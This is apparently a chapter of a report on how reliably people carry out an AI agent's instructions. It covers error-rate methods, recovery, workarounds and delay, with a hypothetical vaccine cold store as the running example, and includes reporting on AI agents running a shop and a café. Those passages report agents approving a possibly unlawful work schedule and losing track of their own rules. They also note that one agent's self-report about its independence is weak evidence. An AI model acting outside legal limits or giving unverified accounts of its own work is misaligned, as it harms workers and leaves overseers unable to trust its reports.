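HEART gives a routine, highly practised and rapid task a nominal error rate of 0.02. A shortage of time to detect and correct errors can multiply that rate by up to 11. If the analyst thinks that half of this effect applies, the multiplier is 6 and the estimated error rate is 0.12.

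SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) is simple enough to work through for the cold store. A guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides an estimate into five steps. The ratings here are illustrative.

1. Decide whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. The agent has already decided what to do with tray 14, so discarding it is an action, with a nominal rate of 0.001. Diagnosis has a nominal rate ten times as high.
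2. Rate eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. Suppose that the labels are small and faded, which counts as poor ergonomics and has a multiplier of 10. The other seven are ordinary and have a multiplier of 1.
3. Multiply. The estimate is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01.
4. Raise the estimate if an earlier failure makes this one more likely. Here there was no earlier failure.
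5. Check the result against a minimum, so that a string of favourable ratings can't produce an absurdly small number.

If the worker were also new to the job (a multiplier of 3) and had barely enough time (another 10), the combined multiplier would be 300 and simple multiplication would give 0.3. One or two more bad ratings could push the answer above 1, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses a different formula, where N is the nominal rate and M the combined multiplier:

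estimate = N × M / [N × (M − 1) + 1] = 0.3 / 1.299 ≈ 0.23

The ratings are harder to check than the arithmetic because they depend on judgment. Rating faded labels "poor" rather than ordinary, for example, changes the estimate tenfold.

### How errors add up over many steps

If the worker has probability p of making an error at each step, she has probability 1 − p of getting that step right. To carry out an instruction without error, she has to get all n steps right. If errors at different steps are independent, the probability of this is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so

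P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With the illustrative ten steps at 0.01 each, this is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. The table shows how quickly it grows.

| Error probability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 0.05 | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

If an agent sends 20 ten-step instructions a day to a worker who gets each step right 99% of the time, she will still make at least one error in about two of them.

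By the same formula, halving the number of steps reduces the chance of an error from 9.6% to 4.9%, and so does halving the error probability of each step. Removing steps is often easier, because the procedure's designer can do it directly, while nobody can simply decide that the worker will be twice as careful.

The result also depends on whether the analyst treats the job as one task or as several steps, which is easy to overlook. The SPAR-H estimate of 0.01 was for discarding the tray as a whole. An analyst who divided the same job into ten steps and gave each an error probability of 0.01 would get a 9.6% chance of failure, nearly ten times as high.

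Treating a worker's errors as independent is a simplification. Suppose her error probability is 0.002 per step on nine days out of ten, and 0.082 on the tenth, when she is ill or badly rushed. Her average is still 0.01, but because her errors bunch together, the overall chance of at least one error in a ten-step instruction is about 7.5%, compared with 9.6% if errors were independent. On the bad day, the chance is 57%. An AI agent that used only her average error rate would send her the same work on both kinds of day.

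### Recovery

People notice and correct many of their own errors, so not every error does harm. If the worker corrects 80% of her errors before they matter, the probability of an uncorrected error falls from 0.01 to 0.002 per step, the same as if she made one-fifth as many errors. Over ten steps, the chance of at least one uncorrected error falls from 9.6% to 2.0%.

Later steps reveal some errors but not others. If a worker sent to fetch the vials in tray 14 takes an empty tray by mistake, she will find out when she looks for the vials. If she takes tray 41, which looks just like tray 14, the remaining steps may not reveal the mistake to her or to the AI agent. Asking her to read out the number on the tray she is holding adds a step that could itself go wrong, but it gives them a chance to catch the mistake and correct it.

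The opportunity to recover from an error also has to come before an irreversible step. Xiao and colleagues describe three stages of recovery: detection, indication and correction. Detecting an error is of little use if the worker has already put the vials in a sealed waste container. It would be safer for the agent to have her set the tray aside in a marked part of the refrigerator, send a photograph of the label, and discard the tray only after the agent has checked the number.

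Simulator tests of nuclear crews show how much recovery from errors can matter. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) compared human reliability analysts' predictions with the actions of real crews. In one simulated accident, the reactor lost its normal supply of cooling water, and misleading water-level readings made the problem harder to recognise. Seven of ten crews didn't start an emergency cooling procedure before the steam generators ran dry, but all seven started it before the reactor core would have been damaged.

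Most of the analysts had been too pessimistic about that second chance. They had assumed, as is common practice, that a crew that fails once is more likely to fail again. According to the NRC's report on the study, they should also have considered what the crew learns as the situation changes. In a cold store, too, a worker who misses a step may be more likely to miss the next one if she is tired, but less likely if the first error sets off an alarm.

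### Error rates in ordinary work

Hospital work gives a better idea of how often someone who handles trays will make errors. In *How Many Hospital Pharmacy Medication Dispensing Errors Go Undetected?*, Cina, Gandhi and colleagues (2006) found errors in 3.6% of 140,755 doses that pharmacy technicians had filled. The pharmacists who checked the doses caught 79% of the errors, so 0.75% of all doses left the pharmacy with an error.

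Errors appear to be more common in giving medicine to patients. In *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration*, by Poon, Keohane and colleagues (2010), observers watched nurses at an American hospital. On units without barcode scanning, 11.5% of 6,723 administrations involved an error, not counting doses given early or late.

Typing data is more reliable per item than either. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, combined results from 93 papers and estimated that people who entered data once made errors in 0.29% of fields. When people first had to find the information in medical records, the error rate was 6.57%. Most errors therefore seem to come from finding and interpreting the information rather than typing it.

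These rates have different denominators, so we can't rank the jobs by them. But suppose, as a rough guess, that filling or giving a dose takes ten steps. The pharmacy's 3.6% would then correspond to about 0.4% per step and the nurses' 11.5% to about 1.2%. The illustrative 1% for the cold-store worker falls between them and is plausible for a person doing ordinary work under some pressure, but the rate in a real cold store could easily be several times higher or lower.

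### How accurate the estimates are

The international study tested the estimation methods more directly. Fourteen licensed crews worked through simulated accidents at a research centre in Halden, Norway, and 13 teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at particular actions. The analysts didn't know how the crews had done, and the researchers who assessed the crews didn't know the predictions.

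The analysts' estimates for the same action typically differed by a factor of about 100 in one type of accident and 10 or slightly more in the other, even excluding the highest and lowest estimates for each action. No method was consistently cautious or consistently optimistic. The NRC concluded that analysts shouldn't rely on any of the methods to produce a safe upper limit.

Many of the estimates were also too low for the hardest actions, where accurate estimates matter most. In one accident scenario, crews had to identify and isolate a steam generator with a ruptured tube. All 14 crews succeeded in the simple version. In the harder version, the radiation readings that would normally reveal the leak had failed, and seven of the 14 crews did not isolate the generator in time. For another action, one team had estimated a failure probability of 0.025, but every crew that attempted it failed.

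Crews had to keep interpreting what they saw and deciding what to do next, but the analysts often assumed they only had to follow a procedure. During the loss of cooling water, some crews were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring the supply that they didn't react to abnormal water levels on their displays. Other analysts recognised the conditions that would make an action difficult but gave them too little weight in the final estimate.

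An AI agent could make the first of these errors too. It might treat "Move the trays to the second refrigerator" as pure action, which has the lower nominal error rate in SPAR-H. If that refrigerator is nearly full, though, the worker also has to decide what to move out, which trays can share a shelf, and whether to ask before acting. A later NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, treats detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams as separate functions, each of which can fail. The cold-store agent is supposed to handle understanding and decisions and leave detection and action to the worker, but its instructions will rarely be complete enough to maintain that division.

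With so few crews, the simulator results provide only rough estimates of how often people fail at easy actions. When none of ten crews failed, the true failure probability could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.17 (a 90% interval). Two analysts' estimates could therefore differ by a factor of several hundred and both be consistent with the results. The evidence that estimates were too low for hard actions is much stronger, because many crews failed them.

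In the international study, nearly every team used a different method, so it was hard to tell whether the methods or the analysts caused the disagreement. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) therefore had at least two teams use each of four methods. Nine teams made predictions for four American crews. This time the analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the trainers.

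The teams' estimates agreed better than those in the first study, though significant disagreement remained. The plant visits may have helped. Some analysts had also taken part in the first study, and most knew its results. Teams that used SPAR-H agreed less than teams that used ASEP, a simplified version of THERP.

Some of the agreement was misleading. The NRC's report describes teams that reached similar numbers for different reasons. For example, one team attributed the risk to diagnosis and another to action. Teams using the same method also divided tasks into steps differently, made different estimates of the time available, and gave different amounts of credit for recovery. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reduce errors. If two teams agree on a figure of 0.01 but one blames the labels and the other blames time pressure, an employer can't tell from the figure which to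 fix.

For the cold store, we would treat an estimate of 0.01 errors per step as uncertain by at least a factor of ten either way. The chance of an error in a ten-step instruction could then be anywhere from 1% to 65%. Five days of measurement, at 20 instructions a day, would give a much better estimate. If the true rate were 1% per step, we would expect about ten errors in those 1,000 steps, and the standard error would be 0.3 percentage points. But someone would have to watch the worker or check the trays afterwards, because the errors that matter most are the ones she doesn't know she has made.

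The methods are still useful for finding what might go wrong. The analysts who described specific ways a crew could fail often predicted what crews did, even when their probability estimates were poor. A designer will probably learn more by asking how someone could confuse two trays than by arguing over whether the probability is 0.01 or 0.03.

### Whether better instructions help

An AI system that can answer questions ought to help people who fail because they don't know what to do next. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory with 153 people who had little or no experience of such work. The researchers wanted to know whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, might help novices acquire laboratory skills that could be misused.

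The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use ordinary internet resources and 77 to use those resources plus leading LLMs from mid-2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks. The preregistered main outcome was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three of these tasks.

Four of the 77 participants with LLMs succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial therefore found no benefit, but it could not rule out that LLMs more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters.

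The success rate on a sequence of tasks can be low even when the rate on each task is much higher. If the three tasks had been equally hard and independent, a success rate of about 40% on each would have produced these results.

The other results were somewhat more favourable to the LLMs. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the LLM group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but this comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who dropped out or missed more than four sessions. An analysis that the researchers added later combined all the tasks and estimated that LLMs raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but the 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62.

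Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The share of participants who reached a given step was higher in the LLM group for 21 of the 22. The models probably helped people start and make progress, even if few finished. But the models also gave wrong advice. For one task, participants with LLMs requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones.

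Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. This may be because videos show how to hold and move things, which is hard to put into words. Participants with LLMs became less convinced over time that the models were helping, while those without LLMs became more convinced that the models would have helped.

This trial applies only partly to the cold store. Participants had to work out a procedure from a general objective, while the worker receives specific instructions for a familiar job. Later models may also give better advice. But the trial does show that a model's knowledge doesn't guarantee competent physical work by the people it advises, so a designer shouldn't assume people will carry out an agent's instructions well just because the instructions are excellent.

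### Guidance from a camera

An AI system can't catch a slip through text messages alone, because a worker who picks up the wrong tray without noticing has no reason to ask for help. With a camera or smart glasses, the system might see the error as it happens. It could compare the number on the tray with the instruction and warn the worker before she discards the tray.

Sending occasional pictures is a much weaker form of help. In the laboratory trial, 60% of the LLM group uploaded images, but those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. This doesn't show whether images help, because people who were struggling may have uploaded more. Participants also had to decide when to send a picture, whereas a system that watched continuously could catch errors they didn't suspect.

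A camera system that watched the worker continuously would raise false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that it detected 95% of her errors and wrongly raised an alarm on 2% of her correct steps. If she made one error per 100 steps, the system would give about two false alarms for every true one. She would get a false alarm roughly once every five instructions and might soon start dismissing the alarms. It would make sense to have the system watch only the few steps where an error would be serious, such as the moment before she discards a tray.

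### Remedies

Barcode scanning helps prevent a common and dangerous slip, doing the right thing to the wrong object. In the study by Poon and colleagues, nurses on hospital units with scanning made errors in 6.8% of 7,318 drug administrations, compared with 11.5% on units without it, a relative reduction of about 41%. The study was not randomised, and the hospital introduced scanning together with an electronic record of each patient's medicines, so scanning may not account for the whole reduction.

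Scanning also left more than half of the errors in place. It can confirm that the worker has tray 14 but not that she has closed the refrigerator door. Suppose three of her ten steps consist of identifying something and scanning removes 95% of the errors at those steps. The chance of at least one error in carrying out the instruction would fall only from 9.6% to 6.9%. Scanning would still be worthwhile if the errors it removed were the ones that destroyed sound vaccines. However, it has to take place at the tray, because if she keeps a sheet of spare barcodes at her desk, she can scan the right code without having the tray.

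Checklists are meant to prevent lapses, but the evidence that they work is mixed. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied eight hospitals before and after they introduced a checklist for operations. Deaths fell from 1.5% of 3,733 patients to 0.8% of 3,955, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. However, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals and found no significant improvement, with deaths going from 0.71% to 0.65%.

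Perhaps the hospitals in the first study improved for other reasons, or perhaps staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Either way, an agent shouldn't treat a completed checklist as proof that the worker did the steps. A checklist will probably work better if she has to enter something she can learn only by doing the step, such as the temperature of the second refrigerator.

The same reasoning applies to read-back, in which the person who receives an instruction repeats it to the sender. Pilots do this with instructions from air traffic control so that the controller can catch anything the pilot misheard. If the agent writes "discard tray 14" and the worker replies "discarding tray 14", the agent learns that she read the message correctly, but not which tray she is holding. She should read the number from the tray itself. The agent will learn more by asking "What is the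 number on the tray you are holding?" than "Are you holding tray 14?", because the second question reminds her of the expected answer.

The strongest protection is to make the wrong action physically impossible, or at least difficult. Manufacturers do this with plugs that fit a socket only one way round. In the cold store, vaccines that must not freeze could go in trays too wide for the freezer's shelves. The worker would then discover the error when the tray didn't fit, whether she had made a slip or the agent had sent her to the wrong place.

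## Following, adapting and refusing an AI's instructions

A person who receives an instruction has to work out what it means before acting on it, whereas a valve told to close either closes or fails. "Discard tray 14" doesn't specify which bin the cold-store worker should use, or what she should do if the tray holds the last doses of a vaccine that a clinic needs tomorrow. She fills such gaps herself, mostly without noticing, and now and then she decides that the instruction is wrong and does something else. Unlike slips and lapses, these departures are deliberate, and they can make the loop work better or worse than if she had followed the agent's instructions.

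### Discretion

Discretion is the room a worker has to decide how, or whether, to carry out an instruction. An employer grants some openly, for instance by telling her to use her judgement when a refrigerator is full. She has more in practice, because an AI agent that gets its information about the store only from her messages can't see whether she departs from its instructions, even if it has forbidden her to.

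Suppose the agent tells her to move the trays to the second refrigerator, and she finds that it has no power. If she puts them in a third refrigerator instead, she makes a repair, departing from the instruction in order to reach the agent's goal. If she reads one thermometer and enters the same figure for all three refrigerators, she uses a workaround, a departure that saves her effort. If she replies that she won't move the trays because the second refrigerator has no power, her reply is a refusal, and the decision goes back to the agent.

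Repairs and workarounds are both violations in the sense of the last section, so classifying an action as a violation gives little indication of the harm done. A well-meant repair can do harm, for example by putting the vaccines in a kitchen refrigerator that freezes them, and a workaround can be harmless if it skips a check that never mattered. Only a refusal always signals to the agent that something was wrong, because after a repair or a workaround the worker can simply reply "done".

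### A shop and a café with AI managers

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents on real businesses, has set up two small companies in which an agent directs human staff. Its earlier tests had agents run vending machines. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* concluded that none of those agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly intervened, and that the agents struggled with long-term planning. By 2026 the company considered vending machines too easy for the newest models, according to the launch post for its San Francisco store, quoted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*.

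The shop is Andon Market in San Francisco, which opened in April 2026 and is run by an AI agent called Luna. SFist (2026) reported that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and told the agent to create a store for less than $100,000 and turn a profit, though the founders didn't expect to make much money. Luna had a company credit card and internet access, chose the merchandise and hired the workers. The work is divided much as it is in the cold store. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that the agent handles inventory, prices and suppliers, while attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. Luna got the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule any staff.

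An agent called Mona has run Andon Café in Stockholm since mid-April 2026. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Euronews (2026) that Mona applied for the permits, advertised for baristas on LinkedIn and Indeed, interviewed them by phone and decided whom to hire. Mona runs on Google's Gemini. Luna began on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) gives its model in August as Claude Opus 4.8. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* names Sonnet 4.6 for the same events, so Andon Labs probably changed the model in between and one of the reports was out of date.

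People at Andon Labs keep some authority over both businesses. Luna told Sherwood News that it seeks a board's approval for changes to store hours, large purchases and shifts in policy. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's site, Luna says it makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, though. Luna wrote the post in reply to someone who had asked for logs separating the human decisions from the AI's, and such logs would be much stronger evidence.

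Andon Labs is also the legal employer of the staff and guarantees their pay. In its launch post, quoted in Fortune (2026), the company wrote, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and added, "For now." These workers are therefore freer to argue with their manager than most people an agent might hire.

### Orders nobody could use

Mona's worst decisions concerned supplies. In the first week of stocktaking it ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove, according to an Andon Labs post that Willison (2026) quotes. When the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones, which would keep but were unsuitable for the fresh sandwiches they were meant for.

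The baristas refused Mona's instruction about the eggs and explained why, but they had to object twice. After the first objection, Mona knew that there was no stove, but not what the stove's substitute would do to an egg. If a barista had obeyed literally, the egg would have exploded. The case suggests that an agent should treat an objection as a sign that it misunderstands the room, and ask what else it is missing before it sends a new plan.

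Other mistakes went through. PC Gamer reports that Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for what the Associated Press called a tiny café. It sometimes bought far too much bread and sometimes failed to order any, which left the café without sandwiches. A missing order is harder for staff to fix than an excessive one. They can leave surplus gloves in the box, but when no bread is coming they have to notice in time and have the money and permission to buy some elsewhere. Being free to decide how to make a sandwich doesn't help them with this.

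The baristas also kept a record of Mona's strangest purchases by putting them on a shelf that customers could see, which they named the "Hall of Shame". Barista Kajetan Grzelczak told Euronews that the collection included 10 litres of oil and 9 litres of coconut milk. Displaying the items is better practice than quietly throwing them away, because anyone from Andon Labs who visits can see what the agent got wrong. The shelf would improve Mona's ordering only if the records Mona orders from also included its contents.

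### The attendance rule

At Andon Market, one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to The Next Web and The Star, which quotes Andon Labs' post of 14 August. Other press reports say the worker missed those shifts. TechFeed, summarising an article in The Decoder, adds that the worker once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. The same worker also bought snacks with the company card, ignored instructions and left the sales floor without permission.

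Luna had written a rule about lateness in its employee handbook six days before the hiring. The rule provided for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and possible dismissal if the lateness continued. But the handbook "disappeared" from Luna's memory, as Andon Labs put it. A language model works only from the text in front of it, so an agent that runs for months has to store older documents and retrieve them when they matter, and nothing prompted Luna to retrieve this one. It formally recorded six of the late arrivals and did not mention the other 11. The six it recorded were enough to call for a warning if three of them fell within 30 days, but Luna no longer had the rule to apply to them.

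Luna was lenient in other ways too. According to TechFeed, an earlier Andon Labs instalment reported that Luna and Mona between them approved all 26 leave requests and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. Luna also approved a seven-day working week that may have broken California labour law. The 2025 safety report found that the earlier agents regularly put pleasing customers before profit, and Luna and Mona seem to have treated staff the same way.

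When an agent is this agreeable, workers hardly need to use their discretion to depart from its instructions, because they can ask for different ones. If an agent accepts every request, its approval also carries no information, so Andon Labs can't use the 26 approvals to learn which absences the shop could cover. The same weakness could make refusals less useful. The baristas were right about the eggs, but an agent that accepts every objection would also accept one from a worker who simply didn't feel like carrying boxes.

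### Who decided the dismissal

In August, Andon Labs announced that an AI boss had fired a human employee, for the first time as far as it knew. The following account of the steps behind the announcement comes mainly from TechFeed.

1. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and, in the words The Star quotes, to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit."
2. Luna found the rule and proposed a mild response, which TechFeed describes as a spoken caution and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, relaying TIME magazine, as a formal warning.
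3. The researchers pointed out that several formal conversations, including a written warning, had already taken place.
4. Luna went through the whole history and recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative.
5. A person carried out the dismissal, since Luna had advised that it should happen in a conversation.

The written warning in the third step seems to conflict with the report that Luna and Mona never warned anyone, but both could be true if the warning came after the earlier instalment.

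Luna recommended the dismissal but did not fire the worker unaided. Andon Labs raised the question, hinted at an answer, supplied the fact that changed Luna's first answer and carried out the dismissal. The company admits that it had to remind Luna to act. According to Ynetnews, it also told TIME that its people step in only when the agent makes an illegal or unethical decision. Luna's leniency about lateness was neither, so they went beyond their own rule in this case.

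Co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier". That seems likely, so the case is better evidence of an agent failing to supervise than of one supervising harshly.

Andon Labs then replayed the scenario three times on each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, while GPT-5.6 Terra never did. In a separate test, the older GPT-4o recommended it in 20% of runs. The company concluded that more capable models were more willing to dismiss. Three runs per model is weak evidence for this, since a model that recommends dismissal 40% of the time would do so in all three runs about one time in 16. The replays also presented the models with a question that Luna had failed to consider for weeks. They therefore test judgement once someone has raised the problem, and give little evidence about whether a newer model would have raised it.

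The search for a replacement showed the same pattern. The applicant's record gave several reasons for caution, but the models recommended hiring in all 21 replays and treated frequent job changes as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded them of what the dismissed worker had done, they switched to checking references first in 18 of the 21. Luna failed to reach any referees, but still gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring. Andon Labs insisted on at least one reference, so the applicant didn't get the job.

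### What the workers said, and the money

The staff's accounts of Luna differ widely. One part-time worker, who had been at the shop since it opened, told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal hadn't unsettled him, and he was more worried that Luna was losing the shop money. Ynetnews, again relaying TIME, reports that other workers found the experience "nauseating and disgusting". Luna had hired only three people before the dismissal, so either remark may be one person's view. The two are also compatible, since a job can be easy and still feel degrading. A more ordinary complaint in Stockholm was that Mona often messaged the baristas on Slack, a workplace chat service, when they were off duty.

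Reports of the shop's finances conflict. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* describes the shop as "down $62k" after four months, whereas TIME gave a remaining balance of $61,186, which would mean a loss of about $39,000 from a starting budget of $100,000. Because $62k and $61,186 are so close, someone may have mistaken the money left for the money lost, in which case the smaller loss would be correct. Rent, at $7,500 a month, would account for $30,000 over four months if it came out of the same budget.

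The café started with a budget of more than $21,000. By the time Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported on it, the café had made a little over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of the budget left. If the sales revenue went into the same account, Mona had spent about $22,000, some of it probably on one-off opening costs. New cafés and boutiques often lose money under human managers too, and Andon Labs ran no shop for comparison. The losses therefore can't show how much the agents' mistakes cost, or how much more the businesses would have lost if the staff had cooked the eggs.

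### Departures in larger workplaces

Two small businesses with a handful of staff can illustrate repair and refusal, but measuring how often people depart from a computer's instructions takes a larger workplace, such as a warehouse. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, studied packers at the Chinese company Alibaba, where an algorithm prescribes which box to use for each order and how to pack it. The packers departed from the algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages, and on the whole this slowed packing.

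The researchers distinguished two reasons why packers departed from the algorithm's instructions. In some cases the packer had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. For instance, a person can see that a soft item will fold, but a program that has only the item's listed dimensions can't account for this. In other cases the prescribed arrangement was too intricate, and the packer couldn't or wouldn't reproduce it and used a larger box instead. Departures based on better information are repairs. Switching to a larger box looks like a workaround, although it is closer to inability to comply when the items really won't fit.

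Sun and colleagues then changed the algorithm to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and adjust the prescription for those in advance. In a randomised field experiment, this reduced the share of these packages that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and cut their average packing time by 4.5%. The gain was modest but came without stricter supervision, so a slightly wasteful instruction can work better than a theoretically optimal one if workers are more likely to follow it.

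Delivery drivers also leave the route that software plans for them, often because they know where they can park or which street is blocked in the morning. In 2021 Amazon held a research competition, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as scientific partner, to develop software that could learn from drivers' choices. Entrants received data on thousands of routes that Amazon's drivers had driven in American cities and had to predict the order in which experienced drivers would visit their stops. The competition couldn't measure how much time any single departure saved, because a driver who leaves the planned route doesn't also drive the planned one that day.

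In hospitals, barcode scanning, which the last section recommended against wrong-object slips, works only if the nurse scans the patient's own wristband and the drug at the bedside. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) identified 15 types of workaround at five hospitals, using observation, interviews and the systems' logs. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes to carts, doorjambs and belt rings, and carried several patients' pre-scanned drugs on one cart. They overrode the system's alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medications.

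Koppel and colleagues counted 31 causes of these departures from procedure, including smudged labels, dead batteries, unreliable wireless connections and wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, so laziness would be a poor explanation. A nurse with a patient in pain and a scanner that isn't working is still trying to reach the system's goal, and her departure begins as a repair. It becomes a workaround when she keeps using the barcode on the doorjamb after the scanner is working again, because it is quicker. From then on, the log shows a correct scan for every dose, whether or not the right patient received it.

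These cases suggest that departing from instructions helps when workers act on something they can see and the software can't, and soon find out whether they were right. The packer who folds a shirt and the driver who avoids a blocked street both find out within minutes. The nurse's shortcut removes a protection against a rare event. It will seem to work hundreds of times, since most patients would have received the right drug anyway, so she comes to think the scan is pointless. In the cold store, the worker can be trusted to judge which shelf has room, but less so to judge whether a tray that spent an hour at 12 °C is still usable, because she can't see that damage and will never meet the person who receives the dose.

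### Hiring strangers

Andon Labs' staff work in one place and know their agent's habits. On RentAHuman, a website that appeared in 2026, AI agents can hire strangers for single physical tasks. The number of people who sign up to such a site measures how many would like the work, not how much work agents buy. The number of completed and paid tasks is more useful for that, but it is only as reliable as the check on completion.

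That check is difficult for an agent that cannot observe the work directly. If it pays on receipt of a photograph, it may be paying for work that was not done properly. A stranger hired to move vaccines could photograph the right trays in the right refrigerator, then leave the refrigerator door open. A fresh code, handwritten on paper and visible in the picture, would prove that the picture is new, but not that the vaccines stayed cold on the way. To check that, the agent would need readings from a thermometer that travels with them.

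One-off hiring also discourages workers from departing from instructions when they should. A stranger paid to do what the listing describes has good reason to move the trays into the dead refrigerator, take the picture and collect the money. Refusing would take time and might earn nothing. An agent should pay for a justified refusal as it would for the completed task, so that workers have a reason to report such problems.

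### The obedient worker and the silent corrector

One worker in the cold store might carry out every instruction exactly, while another changes any instruction she thinks is wrong and replies "done" whether or not she changed it. Most employers would prefer the second worker, and unions have long known why. In a work-to-rule, employees protest by doing exactly what the rules require and no more, which greatly slows the work.

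Some illustrative numbers show what is lost because of the preference. Suppose 5% of the agent's instructions are faulty, so 50 of every 1,000 would cause harm if someone followed them. The correcting worker recognises and corrects 80% of the faulty ones, but she also misjudges 2% of the sound ones and spoils them by changing them. The last row of the table adds a worker with the same judgement who asks before she departs from an instruction. Suppose also that she always gets a correct answer.

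| Worker | Faulty instructions carried out | Sound instructions spoiled | Bad outcomes | Faults the designers can learn of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys literally | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Corrects silently | 10 | 19 | 29 | 10 |
| Asks first | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50 |

The silent corrector prevents 21 bad outcomes on balance, but she misleads the designers. Their log records her as following all 1,000 instructions, 29 of which turned out badly. They will estimate the agent's fault rate at 2.9% when it is 5%, and spend time looking for flaws in 19 instructions that had none. They will never learn about the 40 faults she repaired, so the agent will keep making them.

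The damage shows when she leaves. If her replacement follows instructions literally, bad outcomes rise from 29 to 50 per 1,000, and he looks careless even though he is doing exactly what the agent tells him. The same would happen if the company tested its agent in one store with an excellent worker and then sold it to a hundred stores with ordinary workers. Andon Labs avoided a version of this mistake by publishing its reminders to Luna. Without them, someone who saw only the dismissal would have thought the agent a much better manager than it was.

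Silent correction can also outlive its usefulness. With q for the share of faulty instructions, h for the share of those that the worker puts right and f for the share of sound ones that she spoils, her corrections reduce the number of bad outcomes only if

q × h > (1 − q) × f

With h at 80% and f at 2%, this holds when more than about 2.4% of instructions are faulty. If the designers brought the rate down to 1%, a literal worker would have 10 bad outcomes per 1,000 instructions and the silent corrector about 22. Her corrections would then make the loop worse, even with the same skill and good intentions, and nobody would notice because she would still report "done". If following a faulty instruction does ten times as much harm as spoiling a sound one, the threshold falls to about 0.25%, so a worker who suspects that an instruction will freeze the whole stock should still stop.

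Asking first does better than both habits in the table and adds few messages. At 20 instructions a day, the 1,000 instructions take 50 days and produce 59 questions, or a little over one a day. However, this result depends heavily on the assumption that the worker always gets a correct answer, and Mona gave a wrong one when it suggested the high-speed oven for the eggs. Questions about serious or irreversible steps should therefore go to a person with authority over the agent, at least until the agent has shown that it can answer them.

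When there is no time to ask, the worker can still fix the problem and report it afterwards. The agent could make reporting easy by asking "What did you do differently?" at the end of each task. It could also test whether the worker's confirmations are reliable. If it asks her to move tray 99, which doesn't exist, and she replies "done", the designers have reason to doubt the other confirmations in the log.

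## Delay: what human response time does to a loop

Even a worker who sees accurately and follows sound instructions exactly takes time, and in the cold store that time may determine whether the vaccines survive. The agent has to wait for much more than the worker's reaction time, which is the interval between a signal and the start of a person's response, as this illustrative breakdown of one request shows.

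| Part of the delay | In the cold store | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting while she is busy | She finishes unloading a delivery | 5 min |
| Noticing the request | She takes out her phone | 2 min |
| Understanding it | She reads the message and works out which refrigerator it means | 45 s |
| Choosing what to do | She decides where the trays will fit | 15 s |
| Moving | She carries the trays across | 6 min |
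| Reporting back | She types "done" | 1 min |

The worker starts moving the trays after 8 minutes and finishes after 14. The agent learns that she has finished after 15 minutes, only one of which was spent thinking.

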